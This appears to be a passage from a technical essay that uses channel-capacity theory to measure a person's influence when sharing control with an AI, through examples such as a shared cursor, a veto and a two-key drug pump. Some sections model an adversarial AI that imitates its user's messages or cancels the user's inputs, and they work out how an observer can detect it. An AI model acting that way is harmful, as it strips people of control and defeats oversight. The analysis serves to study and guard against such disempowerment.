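Experiments usually compare particular policies. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI that helps one person while a bystander pursues their own goals in the same small grid world. They measured the bystander's effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the bystander's actions and later states under the policies that everyone actually follows. The bystander counts as disempowered if this figure, summed over an episode, is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference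 assistant, which in the experiments acted at random.

The assistant's objective made a large difference. In one condition, the assistant could move any box in the grid and freeze the bystander for three steps. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the layouts, while assistants that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27% of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment depends on the policy and is not a fixed property of the environment. That seems right for most of the gap, but some of the bystander's losses may have been unavoidable. Ruling that out would require knowing the whole region of attainable pairs for each layout, which comparing two trained assistants doesn't provide.

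Whether the AI adds to or reduces the person's influence also depends on the reference chosen. In the veto example, an AI that blocks 30% of commands gives the person 0.2 bits more than an assistant that acts at random, and so blocks half of them, but 0.3 bits less than having no veto at all.

### Bits and shares

A person's share of the influence can also fall while their influence in bits stays the same. Suppose the person turns a robotic arm left or right and the AI opens or closes its gripper. Each has 1 bit, half of the total. An engineer then replaces the gripper with a turret that holds eight tools, and the AI chooses the tool. The AI now has 3 bits and the person's share is a quarter, though the person can still turn the arm as before.

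Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a relative measure of this sort to quantify how far a human is causally responsible for what a partly automated system does. Their measure is H(R|B)/H(R), the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome R that remains once one knows B, everything the automation did. If chance plays no part, it equals I(A;R|B)/I(A,B;R), the person's individual limit divided by the total.

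If one computes the same fraction for the AI, the two fractions needn't add up to 100%. For independent actions in an environment without chance, they add up to

1 + I(A;B|R)/I(A,B;R)

Each party has half with two separate bits, two thirds on the adder, and 100% on the staircase, where either switch fully determines the lamp once the other's position is known. So even a relative measure doesn't have to make one party's gain the other's loss. A measure that splits a fixed 100% between the parties always does, whatever the environment, so a fall in the person's share is no evidence that they can do any less.

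A low share can still be a concern. Douer and Meyer apply their measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a human operator makes the final decision on whether to engage each one. Suppose the system labels half of the objects as targets and the operator follows its advice 90% of the time, departing from it equally often for both labels. The operator's share is then h(0.1), or 47%. If the operator follows the advice 99% of the time, the share falls to 8%. Douer and Meyer find that human responsibility in such systems is often low even when the human performs major functions, so they argue that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" are misleading.

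The operator's capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because they could overrule the system on any object. But the part of their behaviour that the system's advice didn't already predict shrank. Whether that counts as a loss of influence depends on why the operator agrees so often. An operator with good independent information may agree because the system is usually right, and would overrule it when it was wrong. An operator who sees only what the system shows them has the same capacity but no basis for using it.

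## How much does a person's influence depend on knowing what the AI will do?

The person's limit, I(A;R|B), assumes that whoever reads the result knows what the AI did, but a person at the controls often doesn't. Suppose the AI sets its switch for the staircase lamp by tossing a fair coin. If the person can't see the coin, the lamp comes on half the time whichever setting they choose, so they have 0 bits of influence. If they see the coin first, they can turn the lamp on or off at will, so they have 1 bit, even though the wiring and the AI's policy are the same.

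Three quantities describe the person's position:

- I(A;R|B) applies when the AI's action is known.
- I(A;R|C) applies when only C is known, where C is information that both parties have before acting, such as a posted schedule.
- I(A;R) applies when nothing is known and the AI's action is just noise.

If the person chooses independently of B and C, then I(A;R) ≤ I(A;R|C) ≤ I(A;R|B). The table gives the person's influence when the AI tosses a fair coin and the person makes the best use of what they know about the toss.

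| What the person knows about the coin | Staircase lamp (XOR) | Shared cursor (adder) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| a hint that is right 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| a hint that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| the outcome | 1 | 1 |

On the staircase, a rough hint about what the AI will do helps the person very little. Lacking a good hint does less harm with the cursor, because the cursor reveals half of the person's pushes even without any hint.

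### Two perspectives on the region

Capdepuy draws the region of attainable pairs from two perspectives. The receiver's perspective gives the usual region. The senders' perspective keeps the same limit on the sum but replaces the two individual limits with I(A;R) and I(B;R), because neither sender knows what the other is sending.

From the senders' perspective, a person and an AI who both choose by coin toss have no influence on the staircase and half a bit each on the cursor. Capdepuy's numerical search found that each could get about 0.52 bits on the cursor by leaning in opposite directions. If the person pushes left 72% of the time and the AI pushes right 72% of the time, a stationary cursor usually means that both made their usual push, so it leaves less doubt about who did what than coin tossing would.

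Capdepuy and colleagues later based the second region on I(A;R|C). They point out that an agent can't know what another is doing at the same instant unless both draw on a common source, C. This source can help the two coordinate, but even without coordination it can raise their individual rates by giving each information about the other's action. It can't raise their total rate once the information in C itself is excluded, because for any given value of C the two still choose independently and so can't exceed the total capacity.

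If an AI discloses its plans so fully that C reveals its whole action, I(B;R|C) is zero. The AI then has no influence by this measure, even though the lamp depends on its switch as much as before.

### Finding out before or after

Seeing the AI's action afterwards helps the person work out which part of the result was their doing, but by then they can't change what they did. Seeing it beforehand also helps them choose what to do. Capdepuy makes this distinction for a single agent in a changing environment, and it applies here if we treat the AI's action as the environment's state.

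In the staircase example, I(A;R|B) is 1 bit whether a person sees the AI's coin flip before or after setting their own switch, because either way they can tell exactly what their setting did. But someone who sees the flip only afterward can't turn the lamp on deliberately.

In other environments the timing also changes the number of bits. Suppose a robotic arm has four control panels, each with a "left" and a "right" button. The AI connects one panel at random, and the person presses one of the eight buttons.

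- If the person never learns which panel was live, they have 0.25 bits. Only one press in four moves the arm, and only then does the result say anything about which button they pressed.
- If they learn it afterwards, they have 1.06 bits, because a motionless arm now shows that they pressed a button on one of the other panels.
- If they learn it beforehand, they have log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. They can move the arm left or right, or keep it still by pressing a dead button.

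Capdepuy proved that finding out about the AI's action afterwards has a limited benefit. If the person acts as they would have without the information, their influence grows by at most the number of bits they learn about the AI's action. The hint on the staircase reaches this limit. When it is right 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits about the coin and gives the person 0.53 bits of influence. Capdepuy found no such limit on the total gain when the person can also use the information to choose their action.

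Several people working with one AI may each see a different part of what it is doing. *On the Capacity of Memoryless Finite-State Multiple-Access Channels With Asymmetric State Information* (Como and Yüksel, 2011) studies two senders who each have partial information about a channel's state, and a receiver who sees the state in full. If the state is drawn independently each time, each sender needs only what they currently see of it, and remembering earlier observations doesn't help. This applies to an AI that acts at random, independently at each step, but not to an AI with habits, because its past actions help to predict the next one. The proof then fails, partly because each sender would also have to guess what the other remembers.

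### Guaranteed influence

A person who doesn't know the AI's policy at all can still ask how much influence they would keep in the worst case. Call this their guaranteed influence:

guaranteed influence = min over p(b) of max over p(a) of I(A;R)

The AI's policy p(b) is the one that leaves the person the least influence when the person responds as well as they can. The person's influence is the same if they choose first, so the result doesn't depend on their knowing the AI's policy.

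For a fixed AI policy, mutual information is concave in the person's distribution of actions, so mixing two distributions gives the person at least the average of what each would give. For a fixed distribution of the person's actions, mutual information is convex in the channel p(r|a). Mixing two AI policies mixes their channels, so the person gets at most the average. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem guarantees a pair of distributions from which neither side can gain by changing alone. The person can therefore choose their distribution from this pair in advance and get at least the pair's mutual information against every AI policy.

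In the staircase example, the person's guaranteed influence is 0 bits, because if the AI acts on a hidden coin toss, the lamp is random whatever the person does.

In the cursor example, the person can guarantee 0.5 bits of influence whatever the AI does. Suppose the person tosses a coin to choose a push and the AI pushes left with probability q. The cursor stays put half of the time, and when it does, the remaining uncertainty about the person's push is h(q). The person's influence is therefore 1 − ½h(q) bits, which is never below 0.5. The AI can hold the person to exactly 0.5 bits by tossing a fair coin, as before.

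| Environment | AI tosses a coin and shows it first | AI tosses a hidden coin | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adder | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Totalistic | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible veto | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first four environments, no AI policy reduces the person's influence more than acting on a coin toss the person can't see. In the veto environment, however, the worst policy is to block every command, which is perfectly predictable.

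### When the other sender misbehaves

Information theorists have studied hostile interference for decades, mostly with radio jammers and compromised devices in mind. In an arbitrarily varying channel, an adversary can change the channel's behavior at every use, within known limits, and the sender must still get the message through. In more recent work, the adversary is a "Byzantine" user, a legitimate user of a multiple-access channel who ignores the agreed code. The mathematics doesn't require malice, so the results also cover an AI that is merely erratic.

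*Communication with Adversarial Users* (Cai, Deppe and Sangwan, 2026) surveys this work. For two senders, it gives an honest sender's rate as a minimum over everything the other sender might do, which is the guaranteed influence defined above. In the cursor example, the person could therefore send messages reliably at up to 0.5 bits per push, whatever the AI did.

Sangwan, Bakshi and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Multiple Access Channels — Part I*, showed that with two senders, either of whom might misbehave, the region of guaranteed rates is a rectangle. Each sender's code already allows for the worst the other can do, so neither has to send less when the other sends more. On the cursor, the rectangle's corner is (0.5, 0.5), a total of 1 bit, compared with 1.5 bits when both parties can rely on each other to follow the code. With three senders, the trade-off between rates returns, because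 the two honest ones have to share whatever the third can't disrupt.

The 0.5 bits are guaranteed only if the person and the observer share a random key that the AI doesn't know. Without one, the AI can choose its own message, encode it exactly as the person would, and send it. The cursor shows only the sum of the two sequences, so the observer can't tell which message came from the person, and the guaranteed rate falls to zero. An AI that has learned to imitate its user would be well equipped to send such a message. In general, a key doesn't enlarge the region if every sender can get some positive rate without one.

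The adversary in these results knows the code but not the message. An AI that sees the person's push before making its own is more dangerous because it can always push the other way. The cursor then never moves, and the person has 0 bits of influence, with or without a key. If the person and the AI each controlled a separate bit, the person would keep their full bit even against this AI.

A weaker guarantee may be enough in practice. In *Byzantine Multiple Access Channels — Part II*, Sangwan, Bakshi and colleagues (2023) require the observer either to recover the honest sender's message or to identify the culprit, without any shared key. They illustrate this with a simple code for the adder. In n pushes each, the person should push right exactly once and the AI should push left exactly once, which makes n pushes to the right in total. The observer counts two pushes to the right when the cursor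 moves right, one when it stays put and none when it moves left. Only the person could have raised the total by two or more, and only the AI could have lowered it that much. If the total is one too high, the observer checks whether the cursor ever moved left. If it didn't, the AI probably left out its push to the left. If it did, the person pushed right too often. A similar check works when the total is one too low.

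This code carries almost no information, but better ones recover the adder's whole ordinary region, including the total of 1.5 bits. The staircase doesn't allow this, because the lamp looks equally random whichever party starts tossing coins. If the observer only has to notice that someone misbehaved, not who, both environments recover their ordinary regions. The person's influence is then no longer guaranteed, but the AI can't corrupt their message without the observer noticing.

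The disturbance may also come from outside, for example from a bystander who bumps the arm that a person and an AI are both steering. In *The Capacity Region of the Arbitrarily Varying MAC*, Pereg and Steinberg (2019) worked out the set of rate pairs that two honest senders can attain against an outside adversary. Without shared randomness, this set need not be convex, so the average of two attainable pairs may not be attainable.

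These guarantees, like the capacity region, hold for long coded sequences, so for a single push the 0.5 bits is only an average.

### What predictability preserves

In both the staircase and cursor examples, a designer can preserve the person's influence by making the AI's next move predictable, either with a fixed routine or with a display that shows the move in advance. Both methods leave the person a full bit of influence, whereas a hidden coin toss would remove half or all of it, and neither requires changing the actuators.

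Knowing what the AI will do preserves only the influence that the AI's action leaves the person. If the AI vetoes every command, the person has no influence, even if they know about the vetoes in advance.

Knowing what the AI will do also gives the person no control over what it does. The person has a full bit of influence whether the AI always pushes the cursor left or always pushes it right, but the AI's policy determines which two results the person can choose between. If the AI reliably pushes left, a person who wants the cursor to go right can't get it there. Similarly, a person who turns a robotic arm gains no control over its gripper by knowing that the AI is about to close it. They would have that control only if the AI's action depended on something they did.

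## Can acting together give both more than acting separately?

An AI that shows a person its next move still chooses that move alone. But if its action also depends on the person's, or if both follow a plan they made beforehand, their actions become correlated and the limits for independent actions no longer apply. The most they can then put into the result together is the joint capacity instead of the total capacity.

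On the shared cursor, acting together gives only a small gain, from 1.5 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.585. To achieve this, the person and the AI must push in the same direction two thirds of the time instead of half, which makes the cursor's three results equally likely. This requires a correlation, measured by I(A;B), of only 0.082 bits.

Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the correlation, and were puzzled that here it does, at 0.085 bits. They suggested that the two parties might somehow be using the shared information twice. A short calculation gives a simpler explanation. If the pushes match in a fraction m of cases, and left and right are equally common, then

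- I(A,B;R) = h(m) + m
- I(A;B) = 1 − h(m)

where h is again the binary entropy function. Raising m above one half therefore changes the total by (m − ½) − I(A;B). The first part is a benefit: the cursor stays put less often, so it hides the pushes less often. The second part is a cost, because correlated pushes contain less information to begin with. At two thirds, the benefit is 0.167 bits and the cost is 0.082.

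Small changes in m cause little loss, because the loss grows with the square of the change while the benefit grows in proportion to it. If the pushes match 56% of the time, the correlation is about 0.01 bits and the total rises by about 0.05 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues also noticed that the effect was stronger below capacity.

Correlation helps more in other environments. On the totalistic lever, which goes to a random side when the two disagree, always pushing the same way doubles the total from 0.5 bits to 1. On the lever that both push with varying force, pushing together raises the total from 1.40 bits to ½ log₂ 13, or about 1.85, because the two forces never cancel.

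The benefit of correlation can also depend on where the parties start. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a row of tiles, where each could step left, step right or stay. The agents gained nothing from coordinating when they started with two empty tiles between them. Coordinating raised the total from about 2.92 bits to 3 when they started with one empty tile between them, and from 2.5 bits to about 2.58 when they started side by side.

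### What a shared plan can't add

If both parties know a plan C before they act, I(A,B;R|C) is the information in the result that wasn't already in the plan. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that no plan raises this information above the total capacity.

For each value c of the plan, the two choose independently, so p(a,b|c) = p(a|c) p(b|c) and I(A,B;R|C=c) is at most the total capacity. I(A,B;R|C) is the average of I(A,B;R|C=c) over c, so it has the same limit.

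The rest of the information in the result must be about the plan:

I(A,B;R) = I(C;R) + I(A,B;R|C)

Suppose the person and the AI both see a coin that suggests "left" or "right", and each independently follows it 79% of the time. Their pushes then match two thirds of the time, as they must to reach the cursor's joint capacity. Of the 1.585 bits in the result, about 0.43 are about the coin. The other 1.15 are about what the two did beyond following it, which is less than the 1.5 bits they would have had without the coin. On the totalistic lever, the two must always agree to get the full bit, so the coin has to determine every push and the whole bit is about the coin.

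A plan can still let the two parties divide the total differently, for example by assigning turns. The table compares taking turns with acting at the same time. It counts only what each party contributes when it knows nothing about the other's action except what the plan reveals.

| Environment | Best equal share, both acting at once | Equal share, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.21 | 0.5 |
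| Adder | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Totalistic | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Taking turns more than doubles each party's share on the staircase, where each party's choices are hard to make out when both act at once. On the cursor and the totalistic lever, an equal split gives each party slightly more without turns. Taking turns can still help on the totalistic lever if the parties want an unequal split, because it allows splits between one party doing everything and both acting at once.

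Pereg, Deppe and Boche (2024) point out in *The Multiple-Access Channel With Entangled Transmitters* that shared randomness does not enlarge the ordinary capacity region, which already includes taking turns, if the chance of error is averaged over all messages. Entangled quantum particles can enlarge it because they allow correlations that shared randomness cannot produce.

### Does correlation at most double the total?

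To see how large the gain from correlation can be, Capdepuy and colleagues searched environments in which each party has two actions and there are four possible results. They allowed only probabilities that are multiples of a quarter, which gives 35 possible distributions of results for each pair of actions, and 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, environments. The joint capacity was never more than twice the total capacity in these environments, a limit the totalistic lever reaches exactly. Searches with other numbers of actions also found no exception. Capdepuy conjectured that the limit holds for two actions each and four results, but could not prove it.

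A short argument that appears in neither work proves the conjecture for that case. Suppose the person has two actions, and some correlated policy reaches the joint capacity. Now suppose the person tosses a fair coin before every move and switches to their other action if it lands heads. Whatever the AI does, the person is now equally likely to take either action, so the two actions are independent. The new policy is an even mixture of the original policy, which gives the joint capacity, and its swapped version, which gives at least zero. By concavity, the mixture gives at least the average of the two, so an independent pair of policies can reach at least half the joint capacity.

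The proof requires only that one party have two actions. If that party has n actions, rotating them at random instead of swapping them shows that the joint capacity is at most n times the total capacity. This bound does not rule out correlation more than doubling the total capacity when both parties have many actions.

A new example, the two-key channel, shows that it can. Suppose a drug pump has 15 dose settings and gives a dose only if a nurse and an AI select the same one. Counting no dose, there are 16 possible results, and the two can make them all equally likely by coordinating. The joint capacity is therefore log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

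Without coordination, the nurse and the AI can get 1.5 bits by agreeing on two of the settings in advance and each tossing a coin between them. They can't do much better. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that the nurse and the AI select setting i, so that it takes effect with probability xᵢ = pᵢqᵢ. Both choices together determine the result, so I(A,B;R) is simply the entropy of the result. Two standard inequalities limit it:

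- Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) ≤ 1
- −x log₂ x ≤ log₂(e)/e ≈ 0.53, for any probability x

Applying the second inequality to √xᵢ gives −xᵢ log₂ xᵢ ≤ 2√xᵢ · log₂(e)/e. By the first inequality, these terms sum to at most 2 log₂(e)/e over all 15 settings. The case where the pump gives nothing adds at most log₂(e)/e. The total capacity is therefore at most 3 log₂(e)/e, or about 1.59 bits.

Correlation thus multiplies the total by at least 2.5. Nine settings would be enough to exceed the doubling limit. The bound of 1.59 bits doesn't depend on the number of settings, while the joint capacity keeps growing with it, so the ratio has no upper limit.

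A game that Seshadri and colleagues turned into a channel has almost the same structure. Each sender picks a question and guesses which question the other has picked. If both guesses are right, the result shows both questions, and otherwise it is random. As the number of questions rises, the joint capacity grows without limit. The senders can also achieve a total that approaches 1.5 bits by restricting themselves to two matching combinations of question and guess, as the nurse and the AI can with two settings. Seshadri and colleagues are therefore mistaken in stating that the total capacity falls to zero. The gap they wanted to demonstrate remains, because the total capacity of their channel is at most 1.59 bits by the same argument as for the pump.

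Capdepuy and colleagues relate their conjecture to a 1987 paper by Thomas, *Feedback Can at Most Double Gaussian Multiple Access Channel Capacity*, but that paper is about feedback, which lets each sender see earlier results and take them into account in later actions. Thomas proved that feedback at most doubles the total on Gaussian channels, however many senders there are, and that on any channel with k senders it multiplies the total by at most k. With two senders, feedback can therefore at most double the total, so on the pump it could give at most 3.18 bits. The joint capacity is higher, at 4 bits, because it allows any correlation between the senders from the first move. Senders with feedback start with independent messages and have to build up their correlation through the channel.

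### Who owns the gain?

Joint capacity is a single number for the pair, so it doesn't show which agent's influence has grown. Capdepuy splits the information in the result into four parts: one from each agent that is independent of the plan, one from the plan itself, and the synergy that remains once the plan is known. In the examples, the increase from coordination came only from the plan and the synergy. Capdepuy concluded that this increase doesn't help either of two separate agents but does help a single agent with two actuators, because it can count all four parts as its own.

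That conclusion applies to a plan that comes from outside, such as a posted schedule, but one of the two parties may have written the plan. If the AI on the pump waits for the nurse to select a setting and then selects the same one, the plan is the nurse's choice. The nurse can then bring about any of the 15 doses, which is log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits. If the AI chose independently, the nurse would have at most 1 bit, even knowing the AI's setting, because the nurse could only decide whether to match it.

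If the nurse copies the AI instead, the AI has the 3.91 bits and the nurse has none. The total and the record of matching selections are the same in both cases.

The table gives each party's influence under several arrangements. The leader's influence is how much someone can learn about the leader's choice from the result. The follower's influence is how much someone who already knows the leader's choice can learn about the follower's action from the result.

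| Arrangement | Nurse | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always selects the same, known setting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI copies the nurse | 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |
| AI copies, but refuses one time in 16 | 3.66 | 0.34 | 4 |
| AI copies, but refuses half of the time | 1.95 | 1 | 2.95 |
| Nurse copies the AI | 0 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| They take turns leading | 1.95 | 1.95 | 3.91 |

The last row shows that acting together can give both parties more. Each has nearly 2 bits on average, but neither could have more than 1 bit if they chose independently. In the third and fourth rows, the AI's decision to refuse is independent of the dose, so its refusals work like the visible veto on the robotic arm.

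An AI that copies the person doesn't always increase the person's influence. On the shared cursor, the person has 1 bit of influence whether the AI copies every push or always pushes left, though copying lets them choose between left and right instead of between left and staying put. On the totalistic lever, copying raises the person's influence from at most 0.32 bits to 1 bit.

An AI may have to guess what the person will choose. On the pump, if the AI guesses the nurse's setting correctly 90% of the time, whichever setting it is, the nurse has 90% of 3.91 bits, or about 3.52. At 50%, the nurse still has 1.95. Wrong guesses do much less harm here than on the staircase, where a hint that was right 75% of the time gave only 0.19 bits.

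But an AI can guess the nurse's selection correctly without copying it. Suppose the nurse and the AI both read the dose from the same chart. Their selections match as long as the nurse follows the chart. If the nurse chooses a different dose, the patient would get it from an AI that copies the nurse, but an AI that reads the chart will still select the charted dose, and the pump will give nothing. The chart is then the shared plan, and the nurse can only allow or prevent the dose written there.

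The nurse's 3.91 bits also depend on the AI continuing to follow. If the AI selected settings at random without showing them, the nurse would have about 0.26 bits, the nurse's guaranteed influence on this pump.

### What cooperating senders have to exchange

A party that follows has to learn what the leader wants, which requires communication outside the shared channel. Information theorists have worked out what several forms of this communication can achieve.

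Slepian and Wolf solved the case of common messages in 1973. Besides a private message each, the two senders have a message that both know from the start. If R₀ is the rate of the common message and C is the part of the code that depends on it, the limits are:

- R_A ≤ I(A;R|B,C)
- R_B ≤ I(B;R|A,C)
- R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R|C)
- R₀ + R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

The third line contains the quantity that Capdepuy and colleagues later studied, so the combined rate of the private messages can't exceed the total capacity. Only the last line, which also counts the common message, can reach the joint capacity.

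In one special case, the AI knows everything the person wants to send, but the person doesn't know what the AI wants to send. *MAC with Action-Dependent State Information at One Encoder* (Dikstein, Permuter and Shamai, 2012) gives the region for this case. The AI's rate is at most I(B;R|A), the sum of the two rates is at most I(A,B;R), and the two actions may be correlated in any way. If the AI has nothing of its own to send, the person can use the whole joint capacity. On the pump that is 4 bits, slightly more than copying gives. The gain is possible because an AI that knows the nurse's message in advance can help send part of it through deliberate mismatches.

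In Willems's model, known as conferencing, the senders start with separate messages and exchange a limited number of bits before they act. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) uses Willems's result to show that the total rises by at most the number of bits exchanged in both directions. The pump example is within this limit: for the AI to copy the nurse, the nurse has to send it 3.91 bits per dose, and the total rises by about 2.4 bits. One round of conferencing is enough for two senders, but *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2016) shows that it isn't always enough for three or more, such as two people and an AI.

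Pereg and colleagues cite work on channels where a jammer can block all communication from senders who don't confer, but where conferencing at any positive rate, however low, makes reliable communication possible.

#### A go-between

Cooperation can require much less communication when a third party arranges it. *On the Power of Cooperation* introduced the cooperation facilitator, a go-between that learns both senders' messages and gives them short hints.

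In outline, the person and the AI sharing the cursor would each have several interchangeable sequences of pushes for every message. The facilitator would look at both messages, find a pair of sequences whose pushes match more often than chance, and tell each party which sequence to use. The hints only need to contain about as many bits as the correlation they create. *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2015) gives a formula for the rates this achieves. By that formula, hints of about 0.01 bits per push, for both parties together, raise the cursor's total rate by about 0.05 bits, while 0.01 bits of conferencing could raise it by no more than 0.01.

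This is consistent with the limit on shared plans because that limit assumes the parties act independently once the plan is known, whereas the facilitator's hints depend on both messages at once.

Noorzad and colleagues proved that the gain per bit of hint grows without limit as the hints shrink towards zero. They stated this in 2015 for every channel that has finitely many actions and results and a joint capacity greater than its total capacity. The 2016 paper adds the condition that the best independent policy sometimes uses every pair of actions that the better, correlated policy uses. The cursor meets this condition. For the lever with varying force, the gain is at least proportional to the square root of the hint rate, so a hint a hundred times smaller still brings at least about a tenth of the gain.

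Those gains are steep but small in absolute terms. *On the Power of Cooperation* constructs channels where they are large. Each sender has 2ᵐ actions, and a table marks every pair of actions as good or bad. The channel outputs both actions if the pair is good and only an error if it is bad. Almost all pairs in any large block of the table are bad, so senders who act independently get at most about 1.24m bits in total when m is large. But every short stretch of every row contains at least one good pair. The first sender can therefore choose any row, while the second sender's message selects a stretch of columns. The facilitator knows the row and the stretch, and tells the second sender which column in the stretch to use. A hint only slightly longer than log₂ m bits brings the total close to 2m bits.

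Whether a vanishingly small hint can produce a sudden jump depends on how one counts errors. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2018), in *Can Negligible Cooperation Increase Capacity?*, proved that there is no jump if the chance of error is averaged over all messages. If every message has to get through reliably, a jump does occur on some channels, according to *Negligible Cooperation* (2019).

The facilitator can coordinate a person and an AI with tiny hints, but it must first find out what they both want. *Negligible Cooperation* notes that each of them must send the facilitator at least half as many bits as the pair stands to gain.

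## When do added actuators enlarge what both can do?

Coordination lets a person and an AI do more with the controls they already share. An engineer can also add controls, such as a stronger motor, a second arm or a new button. Some additions give both parties more influence than before, but others reduce the person's influence even though the person keeps every control they had.

### When the old region survives

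If an engineer adds new settings for either party or both, and every old pair of settings stays available with the same effect, the new capacity region contains the old one.

To prove this, take any pair of rates that the two parties could achieve before. The codes that achieved it use only the old settings, so the parties can use the same codes in the new environment. The observer then sees the same results with the same probabilities and makes no more mistakes than before, so the old pair of rates lies in the new region too. The proof still works if the new result shows more than the old one did, because the observer can ignore the extra information.

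A new device meets the condition if it has an "off" position that leaves everything else as it was, but a device that is always on may not. Suppose a person pushes a lever with power 3 against noise of power 1, so their limit is 1 bit. An engineer then mounts an AI-controlled motor on the lever, and its vibration adds another unit of noise even when the AI does nothing. The person's limit drops to ½ log₂(1 + 3/2), or about 0.66 bits, and the AI cannot recover the loss. A motor that always pushed with the same known force would not lower the limit, at least until the lever hit its end stop, because an observer could subtract the force.

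The condition also fails if the new device changes what the person's own controls do. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) analyses a common kind of robot assistance that works this way. The system has a list of possible goals and treats each joystick movement as evidence about which one the user wants. It then takes the action that is best on average, weighting each goal by its estimated probability. The user can therefore only reach actions on the Pareto frontier, which are those where no other action is better for one goal without being worse for another.

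Suppose a cursor can step up, down, left or right, and the system knows two goals, one directly above the cursor and one directly to its right. For both goals, stepping up is better than stepping left, and stepping right is better than stepping down. Only "up" and "right" remain, so a user who had 2 bits with the plain joystick now has at most 1.

Aronson and Short found that in open space, the assistance drives the robot into the area between the goals regardless of the user's input. Inside that area the user can reach any point, but only by shifting an invisible target that the robot moves towards. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. A user who changes their mind has to work against all the evidence they gave earlier, so switching goals takes effort in proportion to the effort they put into the first goal. Aronson and Short suggest letting old evidence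 fade. A switch that turns the assistance off would deal with the narrower problem of containment, because it would make every old setting available again.

### More force or a new axis

Even when the old region remains achievable, added actuators can affect the two parties very differently. Much depends on whether the actuators give the AI a new degree of freedom, meaning an aspect of the resulting state that someone can set independently of the others, or only more force on one that the person already uses.

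In the earlier Gaussian example, the person and the AI each pushed a lever with power 3 against noise of power 1. Suppose an engineer raises the AI's power to 15. The AI could use the extra power on the same lever or on a separate axis with the same noise, while the person keeps using the lever.

| AI's actuator | Person's limit | AI's limit | Limit on the sum | Person's rate with the AI as noise |
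|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared lever, power 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Shared lever, power 15 | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| Own axis, power 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The stronger motor necessarily enlarges the region on the shared lever, because the AI can still push gently. The pair (1, 1) becomes attainable because the AI's force is now strong enough for an observer to decode it first, at up to ½ log₂(1 + 15/4), or 1.12 bits, and then subtract it to find the person's push.

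The stronger motor can help a person who knows what the AI is contributing, but it harms one who doesn't. To a person who can't tell what the AI is doing, the motor's extra force is only a disturbance, and their influence falls by more than two thirds. Their guaranteed influence falls by the same amount, from 0.40 to 0.12 bits, because a normally distributed random force is the most damaging one an AI of given power can apply without seeing the person's push.

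This question doesn't arise with a separate axis. The AI gets its 2 bits, and the person keeps 1 bit regardless of what the AI does or what the person knows about it. If the AI also kept its old motor on the lever, with power 3, every corner of the old region would move 2 bits in the AI's favour. The old conflict over the lever would remain, but the new axis wouldn't add to it.

A new axis for the person also increases how much they can guarantee. If a person and an AI share the left-right cursor, the person can guarantee only 0.5 bits. Adding an on-off switch that the AI can't operate raises that to 1.5 bits.

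### Six channels on a row of tiles

An added action can also open a new degree of freedom in some situations and cause a conflict in others. Capdepuy and colleagues showed this with their two agents on a row of tiles. They compared agents that can only step left or right with agents that can also stay put, each at three starting distances, which makes six channels.

The collision rules are unchanged, and an agent that steps towards an occupied tile stays where it is unless the other agent is moving out of the way.

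| Starting position | Total capacity, left or right only | Total capacity with "stay put" | Joint capacity with "stay put" | Class with "stay put" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 | strongly interfering |
| One empty tile between | 2 | 2.92 | 3 | strongly interfering |
| Two empty tiles between | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 | non-interfering |

With only two actions each, all three positions count as non-interfering, although the agents can bump into each other in two of them. These collisions lose no information. If two agents stand side by side and neither moves, each must have tried to step towards the other, since neither could choose to stand still. All four combinations of steps therefore have distinguishable results, which gives 2 bits.

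Once the agents can stay put, four of the nine combinations of actions look the same when the agents start side by side, because all four leave both agents where they were. With one empty tile between them, the only ambiguous combination is the one where both head for the middle tile, since the result looks as though one had moved and the other had stayed. With two empty tiles between them, they can't collide in a single step, so all nine combinations look different and the total is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

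Capdepuy and colleagues stress that such a small change in the agents' bodies changes the class of the channel, but the new action doesn't make the agents worse off. Left and right keep their old effects, so each agent can still have its full bit, and the new conflict is only over the capacity beyond that. An equal share of the new total is 1.25, 1.46 or 1.58 bits, depending on the distance.

The side-by-side case shows what this conflict consists of. Let the person step away from the AI a fraction x of the time, and otherwise choose evenly between staying and stepping towards it. Let the AI do the same with fraction y. A short calculation gives the person's limit as

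h(x) + (1 − x)y

The first term, a binary entropy, measures the choice of whether to step away, which is always visible. The second measures the choice between staying and following, which is visible only if the AI has stepped away. If the AI never steps away, the person has at most 1 bit, as before. If it always does, the person can have log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, but the AI then has no influence because it always does the same thing. When both step away half the time, each has 1.25 bits. The sum limit never binds here, since nothing can be inferred about how the two agents' choices were related when the pair doesn't move. In this respect the trade-off resembles the one over a visible veto.

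### Three ways to share one control

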